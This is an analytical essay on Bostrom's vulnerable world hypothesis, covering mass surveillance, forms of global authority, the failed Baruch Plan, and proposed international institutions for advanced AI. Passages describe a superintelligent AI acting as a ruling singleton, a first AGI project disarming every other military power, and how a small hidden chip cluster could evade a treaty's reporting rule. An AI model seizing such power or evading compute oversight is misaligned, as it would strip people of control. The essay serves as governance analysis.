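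In Bostrom's hypothetical surveillance system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and both people and software monitor the officers for abuse.

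Bostrom says that if the price of the surveillance system fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of that year's world GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, or 0.8 percent of roughly $130 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. His claim is about right, but he assumes the $140 price rather than estimating it. That price, 38 cents a day, would have to cover the device, the data, the software and the officers. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

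The number of officers need not be prohibitive. If the software wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once a year, there would be about 22 million false alarms a day. If each alarm took one officer ten minutes, handling them would require about 460,000 officers a day working eight-hour shifts.

Reliability is a much harder requirement. Suppose that 8,000 undeterrable people each make one attempt. A system that stops 99.9 percent of attempts would let eight through. That would mean eight destroyed cities in the "easy nukes" scenario, or the end of civilization if a single pathogen release is enough to cause it. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Most of those people would probably never try, so the real requirement might be less strict, but it would still be far beyond what any police force has achieved.

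Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would work, and say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is only weak evidence about the Panopticon, since no American programme has filmed everyone continuously. Still, Bostrom's confidence rests on what the technology might do rather than on evidence from its use. Cremer and Kemp also observe that the likeliest creators of catastrophic weapons are armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states, which are often the same organizations that run the surveillance.

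Bostrom considers locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city, a cruder policy for a world without universal monitoring. At the 1 percent threshold, the policy would imprison 99 innocent people for every real plotter. He expects the public would support it after losing a few great cities.

### What global governance adds

Even perfect policing inside every country would not prevent a war between countries. Bostrom thinks it could make one worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. In the "safe first strike" scenario, effective global governance could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check that nobody rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep some weapons of its own to guard against a state that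 broke the agreement.

Global governance would also help with dangers that come from individuals. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that was slow to adopt intrusive policing could allow a disaster. Bostrom thinks the other states would have grounds for complaint, and global governance would give them a way to make that state comply.

The table shows how each remedy applies to each type of vulnerability. Bostrom says little about remedies for Type-0, so that row is partly inference.

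| | Restrict technology | Change motives | Police preventively | Govern globally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** (easy nukes) | Buys time | Helps little in the long run | The main remedy | Makes reluctant states police |
| **Type-2a** (safe first strike) | Buys time | Could help a lot, since few states matter | Unclear, and may do harm | The main remedy |
| **Type-2b** (worse global warming) | Helps if it brings harmless substitutes | Helps only if the temptation is small | Matters only if the harm is hard to observe | Makes free-riding states do their part |
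| **Type-0** (surprising strangelets) | Helps if somebody suspects the danger | Helps only by making people more careful | Helps little | Can hold back less careful actors, if somebody suspects the danger |

Some Type-2b cases would require much more policing than climate change does. Bostrom imagines a "runaway mob" that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join, or an invention that lets criminal organizations expand far beyond their present size. A state might be unable to break up such a group without new surveillance powers.

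Bostrom claims only that policing and global governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. They could also add to the danger, for example if leaders with such powers became more likely to make foolish decisions about untested technologies.

Bostrom says that with effective global governance the solution to "safe first strike" becomes "trivial". This is true, but largely because of how he defines global governance. If it means any reliable means of solving coordination problems among states, then a world that has to solve one reliably needs global governance by definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about preventing the killing of all humans, noting that it is a tautology that the power to prevent this has to exist somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized". The substantive part of Bostrom's conclusion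 is his requirement that cooperation hold even when a state has very strong reasons to defect.

### Why the capacity might have to exist in advance

Bostrom thinks it would be rash to wait for an actual black ball before establishing global governance, and his main evidence is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their warheads would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved much of the more than $10 trillion that countries spent on nuclear weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited results.

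Nuclear disarmament is a weaker example than it looks. The number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80 percent since its peak of 70,000 in 1986, though the remainder could still devastate civilization. Many strategists also opposed full disarmament because they believed nuclear weapons were preventing a third world war. To that extent, the superpowers disagreed about whether disarmament was a good idea, rather than being unable to carry out something everyone wanted. States might agree sooner on a more obvious danger with a more obvious remedy, and Bostrom himself mentions the successful treaty to protect the ozone layer.

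Bostrom's more general point about slowness is harder to answer. Governments have to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate its terms and set up institutions to carry it out. Holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one is ready to join, another country may have changed its mind. The warning period could even be negative, as Bostrom puts it, if people deny the danger or if governments cannot explain it without revealing how to create it.

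Bostrom imagines having only hours or days of warning to set up policing. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. A surveillance system that takes many years to build would come far too late.

States can pass laws quickly when they are frightened. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly extended the government's powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But 45 days is too long if the warning is a week, and one country's legislature can move much faster than 190 governments. Cremer and Kemp cite the law as an example of emergency powers that outlast the emergency, which is another reason not to leave the design of such a system until a crisis. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful project in calm times might forestall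 a more dangerous one begun in panic.

There are also scenarios with more than a few hours of warning, and they may be just as likely. The short-warning scenario requires a weapon that is easy to make as soon as somebody thinks of it, from materials that people already have. Bostrom allows elsewhere that a black ball might take several years to become easy enough for an ordinary person to use. That would be enough time to screen laboratory staff and restrict equipment, and perhaps to begin building more ambitious safeguards.

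To limit the dangers of permanent surveillance, Bostrom suggests building the Panopticon in advance and leaving it mostly unused. The shorter the expected warning, the less this helps. If a government might have to watch everyone by tomorrow, people must already own the tags, and the monitoring stations must already have trained staff. A system that can be ready within hours is nearly the full system and has most of its potential for abuse. The argument for preparing early is therefore stronger for international agreements, which are slow to make and can lie dormant fairly safely, than for the Panopticon.

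### One reason in favour, without a verdict

Bostrom says his analysis provides a "pro tanto" reason to build the two capacities, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not conclude that the world should build either. He takes the strength of this reason to be roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If, for example, the hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true and the two capacities would halve the risk if it is, building them would lower the chance of devastation by 5 percentage points. That would be a strong reason to build them, but not a decisive one if they also raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by 6 points.

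Bostrom names several dangers of global governance, including despotism and a world government that never allows a better system to replace it, but he does not weigh them against the benefits. He says he gives them little space because they are already well known.

Bostrom's argument also supports only certain powers. Within a country, it supports a police force that can stop acts nearly everyone condemns, but not the suppression of unpopular opinions. Internationally, it supports the ability to prevent wars between great powers and arms races in weapons of mass destruction, but has no bearing on a common trade or tax policy. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with modest steps such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention.

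### Whether readers may take it as a recommendation

Many readers have taken Bostrom to be making a stronger claim. Futurism's *Big Brother* reported that Bostrom argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to keep technology from destroying humanity, which leaves out the "if" at the start of his argument. WIRED's *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019) introduced an interview with him by referring to "his vision of a totalitarian future". By contrast, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents his case for surveillance as conditional and disputes the conditions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development need not be taken for granted.

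Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". They point out that he published the paper in a policy journal and wrote in its "Policy Implications" box that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need worldwide surveillance in real time. They also quote an article in which Bostrom and van der Merwe ask readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Cremer and Kemp think that an aspiring autocrat's use of such ideas is easy to foresee, and that it is dangerous to base authoritative recommendations on speculative thought experiments.

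The statement in the box describes what a general defence would require, and the next item recommends narrower measures for biology, so "preferred solution" is an inaccurate description of the paper. In the TED interview, Bostrom interrupted his own explanation to stress that both mass surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks". He answered the charge directly in *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that he had chosen the name "freedom tag" to emphasize how Orwellian the device is, and that his gut sympathies are with individuals who defy the state. He described himself as "more on the agnostic end" about whether much greater transparency would make the future better or worse.

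None of this fully answers the worry about misuse, which does not depend on what Bostrom intended. Futurism's report shows how easily writers can drop the condition, and a government looking for an excuse would have even less reason to keep it. More specialized readers have been more careful. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the paper under the open question of how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. But a policy journal also reaches people who may act on what they read, and for them it matters that Bostrom describes the benefits of these powers in detail and leaves most of the drawbacks to other writers.

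## Forms a global authority could take

Bostrom leaves open which institution would provide global governance. The table compares the main candidates, which would be very different to live under and would fail in different ways.

| | Who decides | Who inspects | Who enforces | How a state could defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal world state** | A world legislature and courts | Federal officials | Federal forces, or national forces under federal command | Hide weapons, secede, or capture the federal government |
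| **Dominant power** | Its own government | Its intelligence services | Its armed forces | Arm in secret until it can resist |
| **Agency for one technology** | A governing body, within the limits of a treaty | The agency's staff | Usually the member states | Build a secret plant, seize one of the agency's, or leave the treaty |
| **Self-enforcing norms** | Nobody in particular | Everyone who follows the norms | Followers, by treating outsiders worse | Pretend to comply, or form a rival bloc |
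| **Ruling AI** | The AI | The AI | Machines under its control | Hide from it or disable it, if anyone can |

### A federal world state

In a federation, states keep their own governments but give certain powers to a common one. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with a constitution approved by governments and nations, the power to settle disputes between countries by judicial decision, and sole control of offensive weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two campaigns that followed. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control armaments. The Atlantic Union Committee, founded in 1949, wanted to begin with a federation of democracies and admit other countries as they adopted representative government. Soviet leaders rejected all such Western proposals as attempts to impose American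 capitalism on the world.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge suggests that in a federation, world bodies could make and enforce final decisions in some areas, while states kept the final say in others. Bostrom's argument would require no more than this, since it concerns only the gravest dangers.

A federal government could arrest the officials who ordered a secret weapons programme, while states enforcing a treaty usually have to punish a whole country. But a large member might refuse to hand its officials over, and if the federation depended on national armies, this could lead to civil war. The philosopher John Rawls, following Kant, feared that a world government that avoided despotism would be "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife".

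### One dominant power

Bostrom says it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. This could be faster than negotiation, and the superpower might leave other countries alone the rest of the time. He adds that such a dominant country would presumably already provide a weak or latent form of global governance.

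A monopoly on a terrible weapon is evidently not enough for dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come close. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but turned to cooperation after he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947.

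Imposing a global authority by force would be much harder today, because several countries have nuclear weapons. To impose rules on them against their will, a superpower would need something close to the ability to disarm them before they could retaliate, which is the danger in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Rivals who saw a country approaching that ability would have a reason to attack it first. The world might therefore have to go through a period of Type-2a vulnerability to establish an authority meant to remedy that kind of vulnerability.

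The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that any country can dominate the world, because projecting military power across oceans is so difficult. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare have made oceans much less of a barrier. They are probably right about oceans, but a rival's nuclear missiles are a bigger obstacle to world domination.

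### The Baruch Plan

An agency with binding powers over one technology would require much less of states than a world government would. In 1946, the great powers seriously discussed creating such an agency for atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June.

Baruch started from the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants who drafted its plan, led by Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would not be enough, because inspectors would have to work out what each country's plants were really for. If only an international agency could run dangerous plants, finding any other such plant would be enough to establish a violation.

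Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control;
- manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what the plants produced;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognize cheating;
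- license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors.

The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Oppenheimer's group had wanted a "strategic balance", so that no country would have a large lead if the system collapsed. But some government would have been able to seize each plant. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would thus have made cheating faster but much more visible, which would be a good trade only if somebody acted on the warning.

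Baruch therefore put great weight on punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for possessing a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. But he did not say who would carry out the punishment, and he left the nations to decide how severe it should be.

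On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simpler treaty that would ban atomic weapons outright. Countries would have three months to destroy their bombs and six months to pass laws against violations, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Authority, with no veto over punishment | The Security Council, with the veto |
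| **Who inspects** | The Authority, which also runs the dangerous plants | A committee under the Security Council |
| **Who enforces** | Not specified | Each state, within its own borders |
| **How a state could defect** | Build a secret plant or seize an existing one | Build a secret plant, decline to punish itself, and veto any response |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | After the controls are working | Within three months |

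The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied to Gromyko by citing the record of earlier bans. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet all the major states had continued their research and held large stocks before and during the Second World War.

### Why the plan failed

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No plan could work without the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

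Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps, because each government wanted the other to go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet uranium supplies while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

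A better sequence might not have been enough. Inspectors free to search for a secret plant anywhere in the Soviet Union would also have learned much that an attacker could use. Weaker inspection would not have reassured the Americans, and the Soviet test in 1949 did take them by surprise. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

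Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a small army, and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, described the Soviet Union's position relative to the United States as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet documents described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

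The public quarrel was largely about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. No voting rule could make it safe to punish a great power. The veto might have mattered more if the violator were a small country protected by a great power, because abolishing the veto would at least have made punishment lawful.

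*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's best interest. Gromyko's insistence that each state punish its own violators fits this explanation, but the explanation leaves out that a government might accept strict limits on itself and still refuse to accept them before its rival does.

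Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957 with much weaker powers, is an example of partial enforcement. This is plausible, but one failure between two very suspicious rivals isn't enough to establish it.

The plan's usefulness as a model also depends on the technology. Atomic bombs need uranium or plutonium and large plants, which an agency can count and guard. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is harder to control in this way, partly because private companies develop it and its methods are widely known. A pathogen that someone could make in an ordinary laboratory would be even harder to control.

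Even for uranium, Oppenheimer's group made an important technical mistake in believing that the agency could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, and then safely give it to national power plants. Baruch was more cautious. He warned that the public had overestimated denaturing and asked for constant review of the line between dangerous and harmless work. Any narrow agency has to draw such a line, and it may discover an error only after it has handed out the material.

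### Singletons

The broadest category of global authority is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

A world dictatorship, a country that nobody could challenge, or a world federation that could put down any rebellion would be a singleton. Baruch's Authority would not have been one, because it would have controlled only atomic energy. Even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

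A singleton can also be very different from a government. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. He suggests it might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy. He also counts as a singleton a set of values that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to share, because he uses "agency" in a very broad sense.

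Another possibility is a moral code that enforces itself because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that following the code lowers a state's payoff by 4, and that preferential treatment raises it by 10 if all other states follow the code and by proportionally less if fewer do. A state then gains by joining once more than 40 percent of the others have joined. Above that threshold the code spreads to every state without any police, and below it states abandon the code. Somebody would still have to get participation past 40 percent, and followers would have to be able to tell who was cheating. The code also wouldn't deter a person who wants to destroy civilization and doesn't care how others treat him.

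In Bostrom's view, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. That makes the concept useful for thinking about the very long run, but much less useful for choosing an institution, because success is part of the definition, as it is with his "global governance".

### How a global authority might arise

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a trend over thousands of years toward larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. A disaster could speed this up, as the world wars did by leading to the League of Nations and the United Nations, or one group could gain a decisive technological lead. The trend has not been entirely one-way, since the great colonial empires broke up in the twentieth century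 and the UN has almost four times as many members as it had in 1945.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further and argues that a world state is inevitable. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Jebari and Adler present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. People and groups want others to recognize them as equals with rights of their own, sometimes enough to risk their lives for it.
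2. Unequal recognition is unstable. Those who lack it keep fighting for it, and those on top gain little satisfaction from the respect of people they consider inferior.
3. As states come to recognize one another, they fight for more limited aims and begin to cooperate against aggressors.
4. Any state can still opt out, however, so recognition remains a favour until some authority can enforce it as a right.
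5. Only a world state can do that, so the system will keep changing until there is one.

Technology helps move countries toward a world state. Nuclear weapons leave even large states vulnerable, and as destructive power spreads to smaller actors, great powers become less able to ignore those actors' demands. Wendt's world state would need only a procedure for making binding decisions about the collective use of force, and countries could keep their own armies, cultures, economies and local politics. He guesses that it will take about 200 years to form.

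Calling a world state inevitable seems too strong. Even if every other arrangement is unstable, the world might move from one to another indefinitely, or destroy itself before a world state forms. A world state might also be unstable, since many existing states have a near-monopoly on force and still face separatist movements whose members feel unrecognized.

Jebari and Adler make a more cautious claim. They define a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have legitimate authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a loose union. They argue that some version is likely because prominent writers in all three main schools of international relations expect one:

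- Some realists think that nuclear weapons give states the same reason to accept a common power that individuals have in Hobbes's state of nature. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney prefers a system of mutual restraint, in which nobody could use such weapons without the agreement of several separate authorities.
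- Wendt represents constructivism.
- Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, and democracies to stop fighting one another. The political scientist Robert Keohane adds that international institutions are costly to set up but cheap to maintain, so states tend to keep them.

This support is weaker than it looks, because other prominent realists, including Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz, reject the conclusion. Mearsheimer argues that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states, and Jebari and Adler leave liberal writers to answer that objection. Jebari and Adler also treat a union like the EU as equivalent to a world state for their purposes. The two might prevent war about equally well, but a union that members can leave, as Britain left the EU, would be much worse at making a reluctant member police its laboratories.

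Their estimate of the timing is rougher still. From the growth of world trade, which rose from about 25 percent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022, they conclude that if a world system emerges at all, it should take centuries rather than millennia. Even two centuries could be too long, given the estimate they cite from the philosopher Toby Ord of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster before Wendt's world state arrived would be 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 percent.

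### The feasibility objection

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the rulers of Europe form a permanent federation, with a congress to settle their disputes and a common army to punish any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but hopeless, because rulers would never give up their power voluntarily. He believed only a revolution could create such a federation, which might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

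Rousseau's second point is the more serious one, because it applies even if the finished institution would be excellent. Suppose that the chance of civilizational devastation over a century is 20 percent without a world authority and 5 percent with one. If founding the authority carries a risk *w* of a devastating war, it improves the odds only if

(1 − *w*) × 0.95 > 0.80

which means that *w* must be below about 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the route matters as much as the destination. A slow union by consent could pass this test easily, while an attempt at conquest among nuclear powers probably would not. Bostrom also warns against creating a singleton by force, though he adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too.

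Great fear can change what governments will consider, which is one reply to Rousseau's first point. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, officially offered to give them up, a proposal that would have seemed absurd two years earlier. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe support for the offer as tenuous and partly cynical, and it faded within months.

Europe is a better example of states agreeing to give up sovereignty. In the 1950s France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, which the French foreign minister Robert Schuman intended to make war between them "materially impossible". Their union eventually took over more of their sovereignty than most people in Rousseau's time would have believed. But it took two world wars to persuade them, and they also had American protection and a common enemy. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that a world federation would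 need much deeper social ties than existed in the mid-twentieth century, and would otherwise have to rule by authoritarian means.

States might also agree to give up only some of their powers. The philosopher Debra Satz calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. This is the most convincing reply, but it works only for some dangers, because Bostrom's argument requires the powers that governments guard most closely, such as control of the most destructive weapons and inspection inside a country's borders.

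### Which vulnerabilities each form could stabilize

Bostrom does not match his four types of vulnerability to particular institutions, so the matches in the following table are inferred from what each institution could do.

| | Type-1 (easy nukes) | Type-2a (safe first strike) | Type-2b (worse global warming) | Type-0 (surprising strangelets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal world state** | Yes, if it can make every member police effectively | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody suspects the danger |
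| **Dominant power** | Only if it can make every country police effectively | Between other states, but it may attack them itself | Can compel others, but not itself | Can stop others' experiments, but not its own |
| **Agency for one technology** | Only if the weapon needs something rare | For its own technology, if the great powers stay in | Can ration a harmful product | Can hold back research in its field |
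| **Self-enforcing norms** | No | Perhaps, if cheating is easy to see | Perhaps, if cheating is easy to see | Very little |
| **Ruling AI** | Yes, if it can watch everyone | Yes | Yes | Depends on its foresight |

Concentrating authority has mixed effects on Type-0 vulnerabilities. In Bostrom's example of a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, an agency with no rivals could have spent ten more years on the calculations, but no competitor would have been there to point out its mistakes.

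A narrow agency is the easiest of these institutions to create, but it protects only against dangers that governments have already identified. The UN set up its Atomic Energy Commission five months after Hiroshima, and the talks had failed by the end of 1946. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a five-month delay in setting up an agency would have been far too long.

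## International institutions for advanced AI

Bostrom's real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability is the race to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. The race qualifies because whoever is ahead may launch an unsafe system for fear of being overtaken.

Such a race can lead even a developer that cares only about safety to launch early. Suppose launching now carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and another year of work would reduce this to 2 percent. During that year, a less careful rival may launch first, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance of being overtaken is *q*, waiting carries a total risk of 2 + 28*q* percent, which exceeds 10 percent when *q* is above about 0.29. A leading developer that estimates *q* at 0.4 should therefore launch now, although everyone, including the rival, would be safer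 if both waited.

An institution could remove the trap by making rivals wait too or by merging them into one project. A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarizes, found seven kinds of institution in the literature on AI. The table compares four prominent designs.

| | Inspection agency | Joint project | Treaty halting development | Open global investment |
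|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who belongs** | States that accept inspection | States that invest in the project | The United States and China, then others | Anyone who buys shares |
| **Limits on training** | No agreed figure | None for outsiders, without a separate ban | Approval above 10²² operations, a ban above 10²⁴ | Whatever the host government sets |
| **Who checks** | The agency's inspectors | Members, inside the project | A technical body and national intelligence services | The board, shareholders and the host government |
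| **Who enforces** | Usually the UN Security Council | The members | The members, with sanctions or even force | The host government and its courts |
| **Main weakness** | Great powers can shield themselves | Rivals can continue outside it | The two leading powers must both want it | It does not end the race |

### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Before the September meetings at the UN, Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate for secretary-general had also proposed regulating AI along nuclear lines.

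States accept the IAEA's inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site, in environmental samples and in satellite images. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Under an AI version of this system, members would declare their large data centers and training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.

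*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes three gaps in the nuclear non-proliferation system. A country with a veto in the Security Council can protect itself and its allies. Inspectors struggle to find hidden programmes, and uncovered those in Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limited consequences, as North Korea did in 2003. The veto would matter even more for AI. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin and both have vetoes, so the Security Council could not punish the two countries that an AI agency would most need to restrain.

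AI also has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to track. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of enriched material, but a trained model is a computer file that anyone with access can copy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" without a substitute for this physical evidence would lack the knowledge that the original institution depends on. The best substitute so far is the specialized chips that developers use to train models.

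*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by critics who also argue that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that governments lack the agreement about its dangers that they had about the bomb after Hiroshima. An agency could still be useful. The IAEA began with weak powers and developed more intrusive inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. But the new rules took six years to draft, and countries can still decline them.

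### A joint international project

A stronger agency would control the dangerous technology itself, as Baruch's Authority would have done for atomic energy. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers making a global agency the primary controller of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He sees large possible benefits and "immense challenges".

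Other proposals would have a group of countries build AGI together. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments jointly fund and run. Another is Intelsat, an organization of governments that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organization Forethought, follows the Intelsat model. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, and their votes would depend on their shares.

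Such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to gain a monopoly, which could slow the race and leave more time for safety work. It might also keep its secrets better, but it would concentrate power and could reduce innovation. It would be easier to set up than a UN-led project and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China. Forethought favours the idea only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

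China's absence would be the most serious of these drawbacks, because the main race would continue. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik. A joint project would end the race only if every capable country also agreed to ban competing projects, and that ban would need the same inspections as the other designs.

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building it. The project's board would then control a singleton, even if its members had not intended to create one. Allocating votes in proportion to investment, which seems reasonable for a satellite network, would be a strange way to choose a world government.

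### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization, expects that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent its creation, possibly for decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles.

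The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council, which would decide unanimously. The drafters expect that the two could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to permitted AI, or by threatening sanctions. A technical body would run the inspections and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a key limit for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

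The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model:

- Above 10²² operations, a developer must report its code and data, obtain approval and let inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²³ operations, nobody may give an existing model further training.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model at all.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, must keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

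These limits are low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones at that scale.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily but could not quickly train a forbidden model.

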